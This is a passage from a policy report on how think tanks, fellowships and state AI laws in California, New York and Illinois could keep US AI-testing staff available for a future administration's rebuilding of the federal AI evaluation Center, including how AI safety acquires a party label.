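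Podesta then led Barack Obama's transition. According to Time, the transition's co-director, general counsel and operations director had all held similar jobs at CAP, and at least six other former CAP staff or board members were advising on policy. Melody Barnes, a CAP executive, became head of Obama's Domestic Policy Council. CAP also prepared a 600-page plan modelled on *Mandate for Leadership*. Some officials later moved from the administration to CAP. David Hayes, for example, joined after serving as deputy interior secretary, according to E&E News' *Think tank new ‘training ground’ for Obama’s green team*.

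The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), founded in 2007, played a similar part in defence. CNAS (2009) named six people who had joined the administration by February of that year, including the director of national intelligence and the deputy secretary of defence. Only two had been on its staff. Its president, Michèle Flournoy, took charge of policy at the Pentagon, and its chief operating officer, Nate Tibbits, went to the White House personnel office. The other four sat on its boards and could easily have reached their posts without CNAS.

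Staff often follow a senior colleague into government. Inside Defense reported that Shawn Brimley, a CNAS researcher who had written an article with Flournoy, soon joined her at the Pentagon as a special assistant. If a later president chose the head of an evaluation group to run the Center, some of the group's testers might join the Center with them.

Obama did not always choose people from think tanks. Richard Danzig, a member of CNAS's board, was a leading candidate for defence secretary, but Obama kept Robert Gates, George W. Bush's appointee. *Next Round of DoD Leaders?* (2009) reported that Danzig became CNAS's chairman instead. A new president may prefer someone who already knows the job, which would help officials who stay.

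### AFPI and Project 2025

Trump could draw on three groups in 2025: the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the Center for Renewing America, and Heritage through its Project 2025. Project 2025 wrote a policy book of more than 900 pages and, according to ProPublica, built a database of over 10,000 job candidates vetted for loyalty to Trump's cause. AFPI brought together more than 900 former officials to prepare plans, according to its *2024 Impact Report*, and Rollins said it had 298 executive orders ready.

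Brookings credits this preparation with a much faster start. Trump announced 163 appointments during the transition, compared with 72 before his first term, and sent the Senate a record 289 nominations in the first quarter of 2025. But he made only 165 nominations in the rest of the year. He also withdrew 54 over the whole year, which Brookings attributes partly to poor vetting. The preparation may not account for all of the early speed, because a president returning for a second term already knows many people who could serve.

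Estimates of how many appointees came from these groups differ widely, mainly because the sources counted different things. Axios' *Top Trump picks have ties to Project 2025* (2024) counted authors and contributors. A Newsweek analysis, relayed in *ICYMI* (2025) by the Democratic campaign group American Bridge, also included instructors and founders of organisations on the project's advisory board. *MAPPED* (2025), from the climate politics news site DeSmog, counted people with links to any group behind the project. *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement*, from the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, an advocacy group hostile to all these organisations, looked only at their senior figures and warned that its totals were probably too low.

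| Who counted | Whom they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| America First Policy Institute | Its own alumni, up to early 2026 | More than 96 |
| Global Project Against Hate and Extremism | Senior people from AFPI | 27 |
| Global Project Against Hate and Extremism | Contributors to the Project 2025 book | 17 |
| Global Project Against Hate and Extremism | Senior people from Heritage | 8 |
| Axios | Authors and contributors nominated by November 2024 | At least 18 |
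| American Bridge, citing Newsweek | People with a formal role in Project 2025, by March 2025 | At least 31 |
| DeSmog | Senior officials linked to any group behind Project 2025 | More than 50 |

Even by AFPI's own count, its people filled less than 3 percent of 4,000 posts, but they were concentrated in senior jobs and in a few parts of the government. At least six went to the Education Department, including the secretary and her chief of staff. A group of that size could transform an office as small as the Center.

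None of these counts measures how many people got their jobs because of a think tank. *The Trump administration personnel with ties to Project 2025*, a study by the liberal watchdog Media Matters, reports that 144 of the project's 267 contributors had worked in Trump's first administration. Trump might have rehired many of them even without the project.

The groups also published counts of how much of their policy agendas the administration had acted on. Bloomberg Law's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* reported Heritage's 2026 claim that the administration had acted on 283 of the project's 532 recommendations. The claim appeared in a fundraising email, but it is close to the outside count of about half cited in *Trump, Project 2025 and the Dismantling of the Administrative State* (2025). The America First Policy Institute's *Trump Administration Enacts or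 Advances Over 86% of America First Agenda* (2025) is harder to credit, because it came out after only 100 days and included policies that the administration had merely "advanced".

### Labour Together in 2024

British ministers bring in far fewer political appointees than American presidents, and permanent civil servants fill most senior posts. The Labour Party still had a think tank close to its leader, Labour Together, when it won the July 2024 election. Morgan McSweeney had run Labour Together before managing Keir Starmer's campaign for the party leadership, and he became the prime minister's chief of staff in October 2024. Josh Simons, the think tank's director at the time of the election, became a Labour MP.

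Some people who had helped Labour prepare also took civil service jobs. Jess Sargeant moved from Labour Together to a constitutional post in the Cabinet Office. Emily Middleton, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, had been on loan to Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman. Kyle later became technology secretary, in charge of the department that houses AISI. The department made Middleton a director general, one of its most senior officials, to plan a new centre for digital government.

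British rules allow some civil service appointments of up to two years without open competition. The Conservatives accused Labour of cronyism, and the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, reviewed how departments were using the exceptions. These few named cases are weaker evidence than the American counts. But Middleton's case shows that a specialist who helps prepare for government can move into a technical civil service post within weeks, and that making such an appointment without a competition can quickly become a political problem.

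### Whether this helps to fill testing posts

In all these cases, the think tank had access to the winning candidate and had prepared names or plans before the vote. Most of its people who joined the government took posts that a president or minister could fill at their discretion. The cases are a biased sample, because think tanks that backed losing candidates left few appointments to count. For example, CAP's president, Neera Tanden, helped lead Hillary Clinton's transition planning in 2016, which ended when Clinton lost.

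Most testing jobs can't be filled this way because they are career posts, which agencies normally have to fill through open competition. Federal law also forbids officials from giving an applicant an unauthorised advantage. A think tank can tell former testers about a vacancy and encourage them to apply, but a political appointee can't simply hire the people it recommends.

James Sherk, an AFPI official, worked on a different answer to this problem. Schedule F, a plan from Trump's first term, would have let a president replace thousands of career officials with political appointees. A later administration could use similar powers to bring in testers quickly, but the next president could dismiss them just as quickly.

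The director's post is easier to fill, since it doesn't need Senate confirmation. If a think tank has a good candidate and a plan ready, that person could be running the Center in the first week of a new administration. The new director could then use NIST's special hiring authority for technical experts and ask the White House for interim clearances. Preparing for this appointment may be the most useful thing a think tank could do for the Center, because a list of testers is of little use without a director who wants to rebuild.

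A good list would save time in finding people but not in hiring them, as the slow start of the US Tech Force showed. The Center could employ only about 70 technical staff even if it spent all of IFP's minimum budget of $26 million a year on them, so a list of a hundred names might be enough. The list would need to record which models each person had last tested, when their clearance would lapse, what shares they owned and whether they would come back. Loyalty to a president, the main test for Project 2025's database, would be a poor way to choose them.

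### AI policy bodies across the political range

AI policy already has a small example. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened in 2019, studies AI and national security. In 2021 its founding director, Jason Matheny, and two of its researchers, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, joined the Biden White House. Buchanan later became Biden's special adviser on AI. All three worked on policy and strategy, not on testing models.

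IFP, founded in 2022, works with both parties. Its cost estimate for the Center comes closest to a ready-made plan for rebuilding it. IFP recommends paying most scientists and engineers at the top of the ordinary federal scale, and using other hiring authorities to pay senior researchers more. It also identifies money that the Commerce Department could use without a new appropriation, including a fund for one-off investments that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. A new commerce secretary could act on these proposals early in 2029.

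Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1945. Its Day One Project, begun in 2020, asks researchers to write short proposals that a new administration could carry out. FAS also places specialists in federal agencies, so it can supply staff as well as proposals. Its contacts in science extend well beyond AI.

On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) has had an AI programme since April 2023. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan in the White House, joined in 2025. In November 2026, Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* adopted the administration's new term and listed recent work on cyberattacks, encryption and the danger of agents with "secret loyalties" on government systems. FAI could probably get a Republican president to listen more easily than FAS could, and its interest in untested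 agents gives it a reason to support the Center. However, the work Hammond lists is policy analysis, not model testing.

### Fellowships

Fellowships can put specialists into government before 2029. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973 and also runs fellowships in federal agencies. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, focuses on emerging technology, and its fellows work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

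Under the present administration, Congress may be the best of these places for a former tester. Agency leaders can refuse fellows or give them little to do, but the new Democratic committee chairs will need people who understand evaluations when they write the Center's budget or question its managers. The government's own programmes are less secure. In February 2025 Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought people with advanced degrees into the civil service since the 1970s.

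A fellowship usually lasts a year or two, and fellows in Congress don't test models. Fellowships would help the Center mainly by letting technical people make contacts and learn how budgets and hiring work. Fellows placed at the Center itself would also practice testing models.

IFP favours the EPIC Act, a pending bill that would create a nonprofit foundation to support NIST. Companies and philanthropies could use it to pay for large fellowship programmes at the Center. Since AI companies would be likely donors, the foundation would need rules to stop them from choosing the people who test their models.

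### Money from a few donors

New think tanks often depend on very few donors. The brewer Joseph Coors gave $250,000 to launch Heritage, and three wealthy families, including that of the financier George Soros, provided much of CAP's early money. In AI policy, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has supported IFP, Horizon and the Georgetown centre. If it changed its priorities in 2027, several organisations that might employ former testers could shrink at once. Sharing a donor also makes it easier for opponents to portray these organisations as one faction.

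Access to an administration brings a different kind of dependence. When CAP became powerful in 2008, Edwards of Heritage warned in Crowley's article that CAP would be tempted "always to go along". A think tank that expected its staff to run the Center might become reluctant to criticise the new president's plans for it.

### If the wrong candidate wins

If a party loses in 2028, analysts at its think tank may have to wait another four years for a chance to join an administration. By January 2033, anyone who left the Center in December 2026 would have been away for six years. Their clearance would have lapsed, and few of the models they had tested would still be in use.

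An organisation trusted by both parties reduces this risk. CNAS supplied staff to Obama's Pentagon, but ProPublica's *Center for a New American Security* also lists four people with ties to it who joined Trump's first administration, including Defence Secretary James Mattis, a former board member. In 2021, CNAS congratulated staff and fellows on their posts under Biden (CNAS, 2021). A tester who wants to return under either party should probably choose such an organisation, or stay in touch with both FAI and FAS.

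Even a think tank that has supplied government staff can fall out of favour. In 2026 the Defence Department announced that it would limit its ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS, according to *Center for a New American Security*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch. But an administration may still hire people from an organisation it has rejected. Trump disowned Project 2025 during the 2024 campaign, then appointed some of its contributors.

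### Keeping analysts able to test

A policy analyst can spend years at a think tank and still have the skills for the government posts that think tanks usually fill. Flournoy could write about defence strategy at CNAS and then do much the same thinking at the Pentagon. A former tester who spends 2027 and 2028 writing memos would know how to argue for the Center's budget, but might not know how to get the best performance from a new model.

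One assumption in IFP's cost estimate shows how a think tank's distance from testing could matter. IFP expects that the Center's evaluations, once built, could run for many years before needing major updates, freeing engineers for other work. This may be true of what a biological weapons test should cover, but it is doubtful for tests of cyber or general ability, given how quickly models outgrew FrontierMath and METR's tasks. IFP consulted leading evaluators on its estimates, but a new director who relied too heavily on this assumption could end up with too few engineers.

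Some think tanks do run experiments. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation that has long worked for the Defence Department, published a study in which teams planned biological attacks with and without help from language models. The study found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models it tested are now far out of date, but designing such a trial and judging the plans is similar to the Center's work. RAND also does classified research, so it could keep a former official's clearance current.

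At a think tank that does only policy work, a former tester would need to practice elsewhere, perhaps by spending part of each month on evaluations with SecureBio or METR. They could also test open-weight models if the think tank paid for the computing power.

A think tank that supplies staff to a new administration can also lose its own leaders. *Trump-aligned think tank announces new roster for 2nd term* (Bravender, 2025) reported that by March 2025 the new administration had taken so many of AFPI's leaders that AFPI had to refill its top ranks. CNAS lost its president and chief operating officer in early 2009. If the few AI policy bodies with former testers sent them all to the Center in 2029, nobody with recent experience there would be left outside to check its work or to take in colleagues if a later president turned against it.

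## State governments as a refuge for AI safety work

A tester who leaves the Center but wants to remain a public servant could work for a state. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that give officials legal powers over AI companies that the Center has never had. Most of the jobs these laws have created so far are for lawyers, analysts and people who process reports, but New York is setting up a centre that will test models itself.

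### California's reports and auditors

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. According to a California Assembly analysis, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires. The state's Department of Technology may advise legislators on which companies the law should cover.

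The emergency office is much bigger than the Center. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists 1,914 posts and $3 billion for 2026–27, though most of the money is for grants and disaster funding. Very few of those posts are likely to involve AI. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have sent the reports to the state's Department of Justice instead. According to an estimate the California Legislature received, the department expected to need eight people for the work, at about $2 million a year. They would have been attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and none would have tested models.

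A former tester could still be useful there. California's law requires large developers to send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. These summaries can cover unreleased models. Someone who had run evaluations could tell whether a company's reassuring summary was based on a weak test, much as METR did with Anthropic's report.

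According to the California Legislature, SB 53 also set up a group to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing service for AI research. If the state builds it, testers outside AI companies could use it to run open-weight models.

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors of AI systems. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law will have to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors can also seek a state credential as an "independent verification organization". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires companies to be audited, although an audit may reduce their legal liability.

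The agency will need staff who can tell whether an auditor is competent, but the auditors will work for private organisations. A former Center official might have an advantage in getting those jobs, because the rules bar auditors from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company being audited.

Newsom went further on 18 September with an executive order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies and developing an AI "kill switch" that the government would verify. Verification would require engineers, so the order could create more technical state jobs than the laws would.

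### New York's office and testing centre

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and file an assessment of catastrophic risks every quarter. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

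A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will run the scheme and can write its own rules. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the law, slightly more than Congress gave the Center for 2026. The money must cover computer systems as well as staff. Developers will also pay regular charges to the state, which may make the office less dependent on the legislature.

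In September, Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*). Financial Services staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the state promised more full-time hires within weeks or months (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit to police the new law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

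The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, is the better place for a tester. It will evaluate advanced AI systems itself and help DIGIT review companies' safety plans, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It has $55 million in donations and capital. Spent entirely on technical staff, at the cost IFP estimates for the federal Center, that would pay for 30 people for about five years. The Center will probably employ fewer, because some of the money must go to buildings or computers.

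New York's technical staff may soon have more to do. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would require independent audits by state-licensed firms, give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and potentially limit the computing power those companies use.

Illinois has gone further on audits than the other two states. Its SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to have independent audits of their safety compliance from 2028. Most of the technical jobs these audits create will probably be in auditing firms.

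| Law | Who does the work | Main tasks | Hands-on testing by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Receive incident reports and risk summaries | None planned |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency and private auditors | Register auditors and check compliance | None planned, unless the state verifies a kill switch |
| New York RAISE Act | DIGIT, with the centre at Binghamton | Review safety plans and quarterly risk assessments | Planned at Binghamton |
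| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors | Check compliance from 2028 | None planned |

### State drives to hire federal workers

Several states tried to recruit federal workers who lost their jobs in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, which had more than 7,000 vacancies, started a campaign called "You're Hired", with advertisements in Washington's Union Station. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania told state agencies to count federal experience when hiring for about 5,600 vacancies. Hawaii began a fast-track scheme that aimed to make conditional offers within two weeks.

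These figures are for openings, not hires. The states publicised their vacancies much more than their results, and nobody appears to have published a national total of the federal workers they took on. The campaigns were also meant to fill shortages of nurses, engineers and many other kinds of staff, so even a good total would be weak evidence about AI testers. The former staff of 18F are better evidence that technologists will make the move, since many were working for state and local governments a year after their office closed.

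A tester may not have to resign to work for a state. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies, also lets agencies lend staff to states and universities. The employee keeps the federal job during the loan and must then work for the federal government for as long as the loan lasted. The agency has to agree, and this administration would be unlikely to lend anyone to DIGIT, though it might be more willing to lend a tester to a university. A later administration could use the same law to borrow testers from Binghamton in its first months.

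### What the health and climate alliances achieved

States have replaced federal expertise before. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. California, Oregon and Washington announced the West Coast Health Alliance in early September, and Hawaii soon joined. Two weeks later the alliance issued its own recommendations on vaccines against COVID-19, flu and RSV, another respiratory virus. California changed its law so that its vaccine rules could follow the advice of medical societies instead of the federal committee. A group of north-eastern states formed a similar body, and 15 governors set up a wider alliance in October to share advice and data.

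California also hired some former federal officials. Susan Monarez, whom the administration had dismissed as director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), became an adviser to the state in December 2025. So did Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer in protest at the dismissal.

The health alliances moved quickly because every state already had a health department with doctors and laboratories, and the medical societies had already reviewed the evidence on vaccines. No state has an equivalent network of AI testers. A state alliance on AI could adopt tests from METR or Britain's AISI, but it would still need access to the models. The health alliances do not appear to have sent people or advice back to the federal government so far, which is unsurprising while the same administration is in office.

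The US Climate Alliance has lasted through a change of president. The governors of California, New York and Washington state founded it on 1 June 2017, the day Trump announced the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. About two dozen governors joined, and many of their states passed laws requiring cleaner electricity. The alliance's own contribution is hard to judge, because the governors who joined were already inclined to support such laws.

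When Biden took office in 2021, he recruited from member states. Michael Regan, who ran North Carolina's environment department, became head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) within two months. Ali Zaidi, who had led climate policy for New York's governor, became Biden's deputy national climate adviser. The EPA also drew on California's 2019 agreement with several manufacturers to limit car emissions when it proposed stricter national limits in August 2021.

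But Regan and Zaidi took leadership posts, and the EPA's career staff were still there to do the technical work. California also has special permission under the Clean Air Act to set its own car standards, so it had kept a large team of specialists for decades. If the Center lost most of its testers by 2029, a director from New York or Sacramento would know how to enforce an AI law but would have few people to run evaluations.

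### Secrets, models and pay

State employees have no general right to see classified federal information. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for some state officials who deal with terrorism and cyberattacks, usually at the Secret level. A former federal tester working in California's cybersecurity centre might be able to keep a clearance current this way, but it would not give them access to the nuclear or intelligence information needed for the most sensitive tests.

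The state laws also entitle officials to documents but not to the models themselves. A DIGIT employee can read a company's quarterly risk assessment but has no right to try to break an unreleased model's safeguards. The Binghamton centre will need companies' voluntary cooperation to do such testing, as METR and the federal Center do. Companies may be less willing to cooperate with the centre because it will be helping the office that can fine them.

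The pay is unlikely to attract people from AI companies. California's estimate for SB 53 works out to about $250,000 a year for each of the eight posts, including overheads and some outside consultants, while IFP estimates $350,000 for a technical employee at the Center. The comparison is rough because most of the eight would not have been engineers. With so few posts in each state, one or two departures could leave an office with nobody who understands evaluations.

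State offices can nevertheless collect records that would be useful to a new federal administration. By January 2029, New York should have received two years of quarterly risk assessments and incident reports from every large developer. The RAISE Act allows DIGIT to share these with other government authorities. A new director of the Center could request them in the first week and would learn which risks the companies had taken seriously since 2027.

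### How Washington could override the states

Congress could preempt the state laws that all of these offices depend on. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump's order of 11 December 2025 instead gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous.

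Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* says the task force can argue that a state law interferes with trade between states, conflicts with existing federal rules, or is otherwise illegal.

The Justice Department's best-known case against a state AI law concerned discrimination, not frontier safety. In April xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing and similar matters. The department joined the case two weeks later, claiming that the law itself required companies to discriminate by race and sex, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). *Trump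 administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had repealed the law by July. The department does not appear to have sued over the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois.

Some of xAI's arguments could be used against those laws. The company said that Colorado was regulating conduct outside its borders, and a developer could say the same of the RAISE Act, which covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. That argument has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. xAI also argued that forced disclosures violate free speech. This may be the greater danger, because the frontier laws rely heavily on making companies publish their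 safety plans.

The threat to broadband money has been slow to take effect. The federal programme is worth $42.5 billion, and about $21 billion remained after states had planned their networks. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported at the end of September that the Commerce Department still had not said how states could use much of the remainder. California accepted its grant in November while disputing the conditions (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The dispute was over the state's rules for internet and telephone companies, not its AI laws.

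Congress could do far more damage to the state offices. It has rejected broad preemption twice. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the 2026 defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Great American AI Act, the draft that would also have expanded the Center, proposed a narrower ban. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years, while still letting them regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", as Saxena reported.

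The safety part of that draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and others introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's rewritten version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues, and Obernolte had not agreed to it by 1 December. If the bill lapses in January, its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities, which makes a broad ban on state AI laws unlikely before 2029. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, so more states may pass AI laws.

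Preemption is still a risk for a tester considering a state job. If Congress passed the three-year version early in 2027, it would last beyond the next inauguration, and DIGIT could lose most of its work in that time. The Binghamton centre would be safer because it has its own funding and could keep testing models without the RAISE Act.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption have good arguments. A company trains a frontier model once and releases it across the country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for everyone. A White House official told Spangler that such states "should not dictate national AI policy" and that conflicting laws would help America's competitors. Trump has said that a single hostile state could stop a company that needed approval from all 50. Current state laws do not require approval before a release, but their requirements differ.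 New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, California gives them 15 days, and Illinois will require an audit.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors offer in return a national system that would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Some supporters of state regulation also want national rules. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the auditing laws, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

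Scarce expertise is another reason to prefer a national system. If three states each hired ten testers, they would compete for the same people and might run much the same tests. One office of 30 could have several specialists in each field, and only a federal office could readily bring in the weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies. The June draft would also have given the Center's staff a legal role by having the Center license auditors.

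The risk is that Congress passes a national law that the administration then barely enforces. The state offices would lose their authority, and the federal one might gain very little. Trahan's version reduces that risk by letting stricter state laws stand, though it keeps some of the patchwork that companies complain about. That drawback seems acceptable for a government that wants to restore testing in 2029, because New York's staff and records would still be there if the Center's were not.

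## How departures can give AI safety a party label

A former tester might find a public job under the new AI laws in California, New York or Illinois, all of which have Democratic governors. Several former Biden officials have joined Anthropic, which has quarrelled publicly with Trump's White House. Each move may make sense for the person making it, but together they can persuade Republicans that AI safety is a Democratic project. If a new administration rebuilt the Center in 2029, the next one might then dismantle it again.

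### How the label forms

AI safety can get a party label without anyone intending it. Officials who leave government take the jobs they can get, often at organisations that already employ their former colleagues. The governing party sees its opponents gathering there and starts to distrust anyone with a similar background. It passes over such people for government posts or removes those it has already appointed, and they too have to find work outside government.

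An administration can also cause the departures it later complains about. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* names three former Biden officials with roles at Anthropic: Elizabeth Kelly; Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council; and Ben Buchanan, an outside adviser to the company. Chhabra and Buchanan held White House posts that normally end with the president's term, so their leaving does not show that they refused to work with Republicans. Their choice of employer still had political consequences, and the headline shows that Trump's supporters were not the only ones who treated it as partisan.

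Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI in 2025. By June of that year, the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. In spring 2026, the White House turned against a researcher who had worked at Anthropic but had not served under Biden.

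### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the Center. The White House had him removed after four days.

Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that talks over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's AI in classified settings had broken down earlier in the year. The company had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

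The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Financial Express and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeat the Post's account. Transformer is more cautious and says people attributed the removal "in part" to antipathy towards Anthropic.

The Commerce Department gave a different account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but did not explain why.

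The evidence for the motive is thinner than the number of articles suggests, because most of them rely on the Post's report. Mitchell relied on unnamed sources for the change of plan and later altered her story, which originally said Burns would leave the Center. Transformer is not a disinterested source, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which the president's allies have attacked. The administration does not appear to have given a public reason.

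It also seems unlikely that the White House overlooked Burns's most recent employer. Perhaps Commerce officials knew and did not mind, but the White House overruled them. These accounts point to where Burns had worked, not to any party activity of his own. His replacement had served in Trump's first administration. Mitchell noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so at least one part of the government wanted the company's model while another was rejecting its former researcher.

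The hiring of Biden officials can explain only part of this hostility. In Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*, podcast guest Valerie Wirtschafter said the White House saw Anthropic as "Biden administration coded". She also mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had missed Trump's inauguration, and that the company opposed federal limits on state AI laws. The Pentagon dispute might have ended Burns's appointment even if Anthropic had never hired any Biden officials.

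### The charges about Anthropic

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has made the partisan case most often. On 1 March he wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. He was responding to an old interview in which the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that Biden officials had planned to let two or three big companies control AI. *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), from the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America, reported that the post had nearly 60 million views.

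Amodei had already answered a similar charge in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said that every major AI company hires policy experts from both parties and that Anthropic's advisory council includes senior officials from Trump's first administration.

A count by the Revolving Door Project, a group on the left, partly supports Sacks. Its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) found more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry. OpenAI had hired 22, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine. Sacks was right that Biden officials had gone to Anthropic, but OpenAI had hired more and did not get the same treatment. However, Anthropic employs fewer people than Meta, so its 14 may have more influence inside the company.

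Sacks also accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only large companies can afford to follow. He repeated the charge in August, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). In 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he says the company wants to introduce "Woke AI" through "Blue states like California". Amodei replied that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer about small startups, but it does not settle whether the law favours Anthropic over a new competitor that grows past the limit.

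Joining an AI company in 2026 could also hurt a tester's chances of later serving in a Democratic administration. The Revolving Door Project wants such an administration to keep people from AI companies out of senior jobs, especially in AI policy and procurement. A former official who spent two years at OpenAI could therefore face suspicion from Republicans for having served under Biden and from Democrats for having worked in the industry. Because the demand concerns senior posts, it would affect a future director of the Center more than a junior evaluator.

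### The charges about funders and fellowships

In November 2025 Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. He drew on work by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

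In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Open Philanthropy said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about job losses, bias and cheating, not the catastrophes these donors emphasise. That counts against the claim that the donors created the public's distrust. But Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, and Moskovitz has given heavily to Democrats, including $20 million pledged in 2016 to help defeat Trump.

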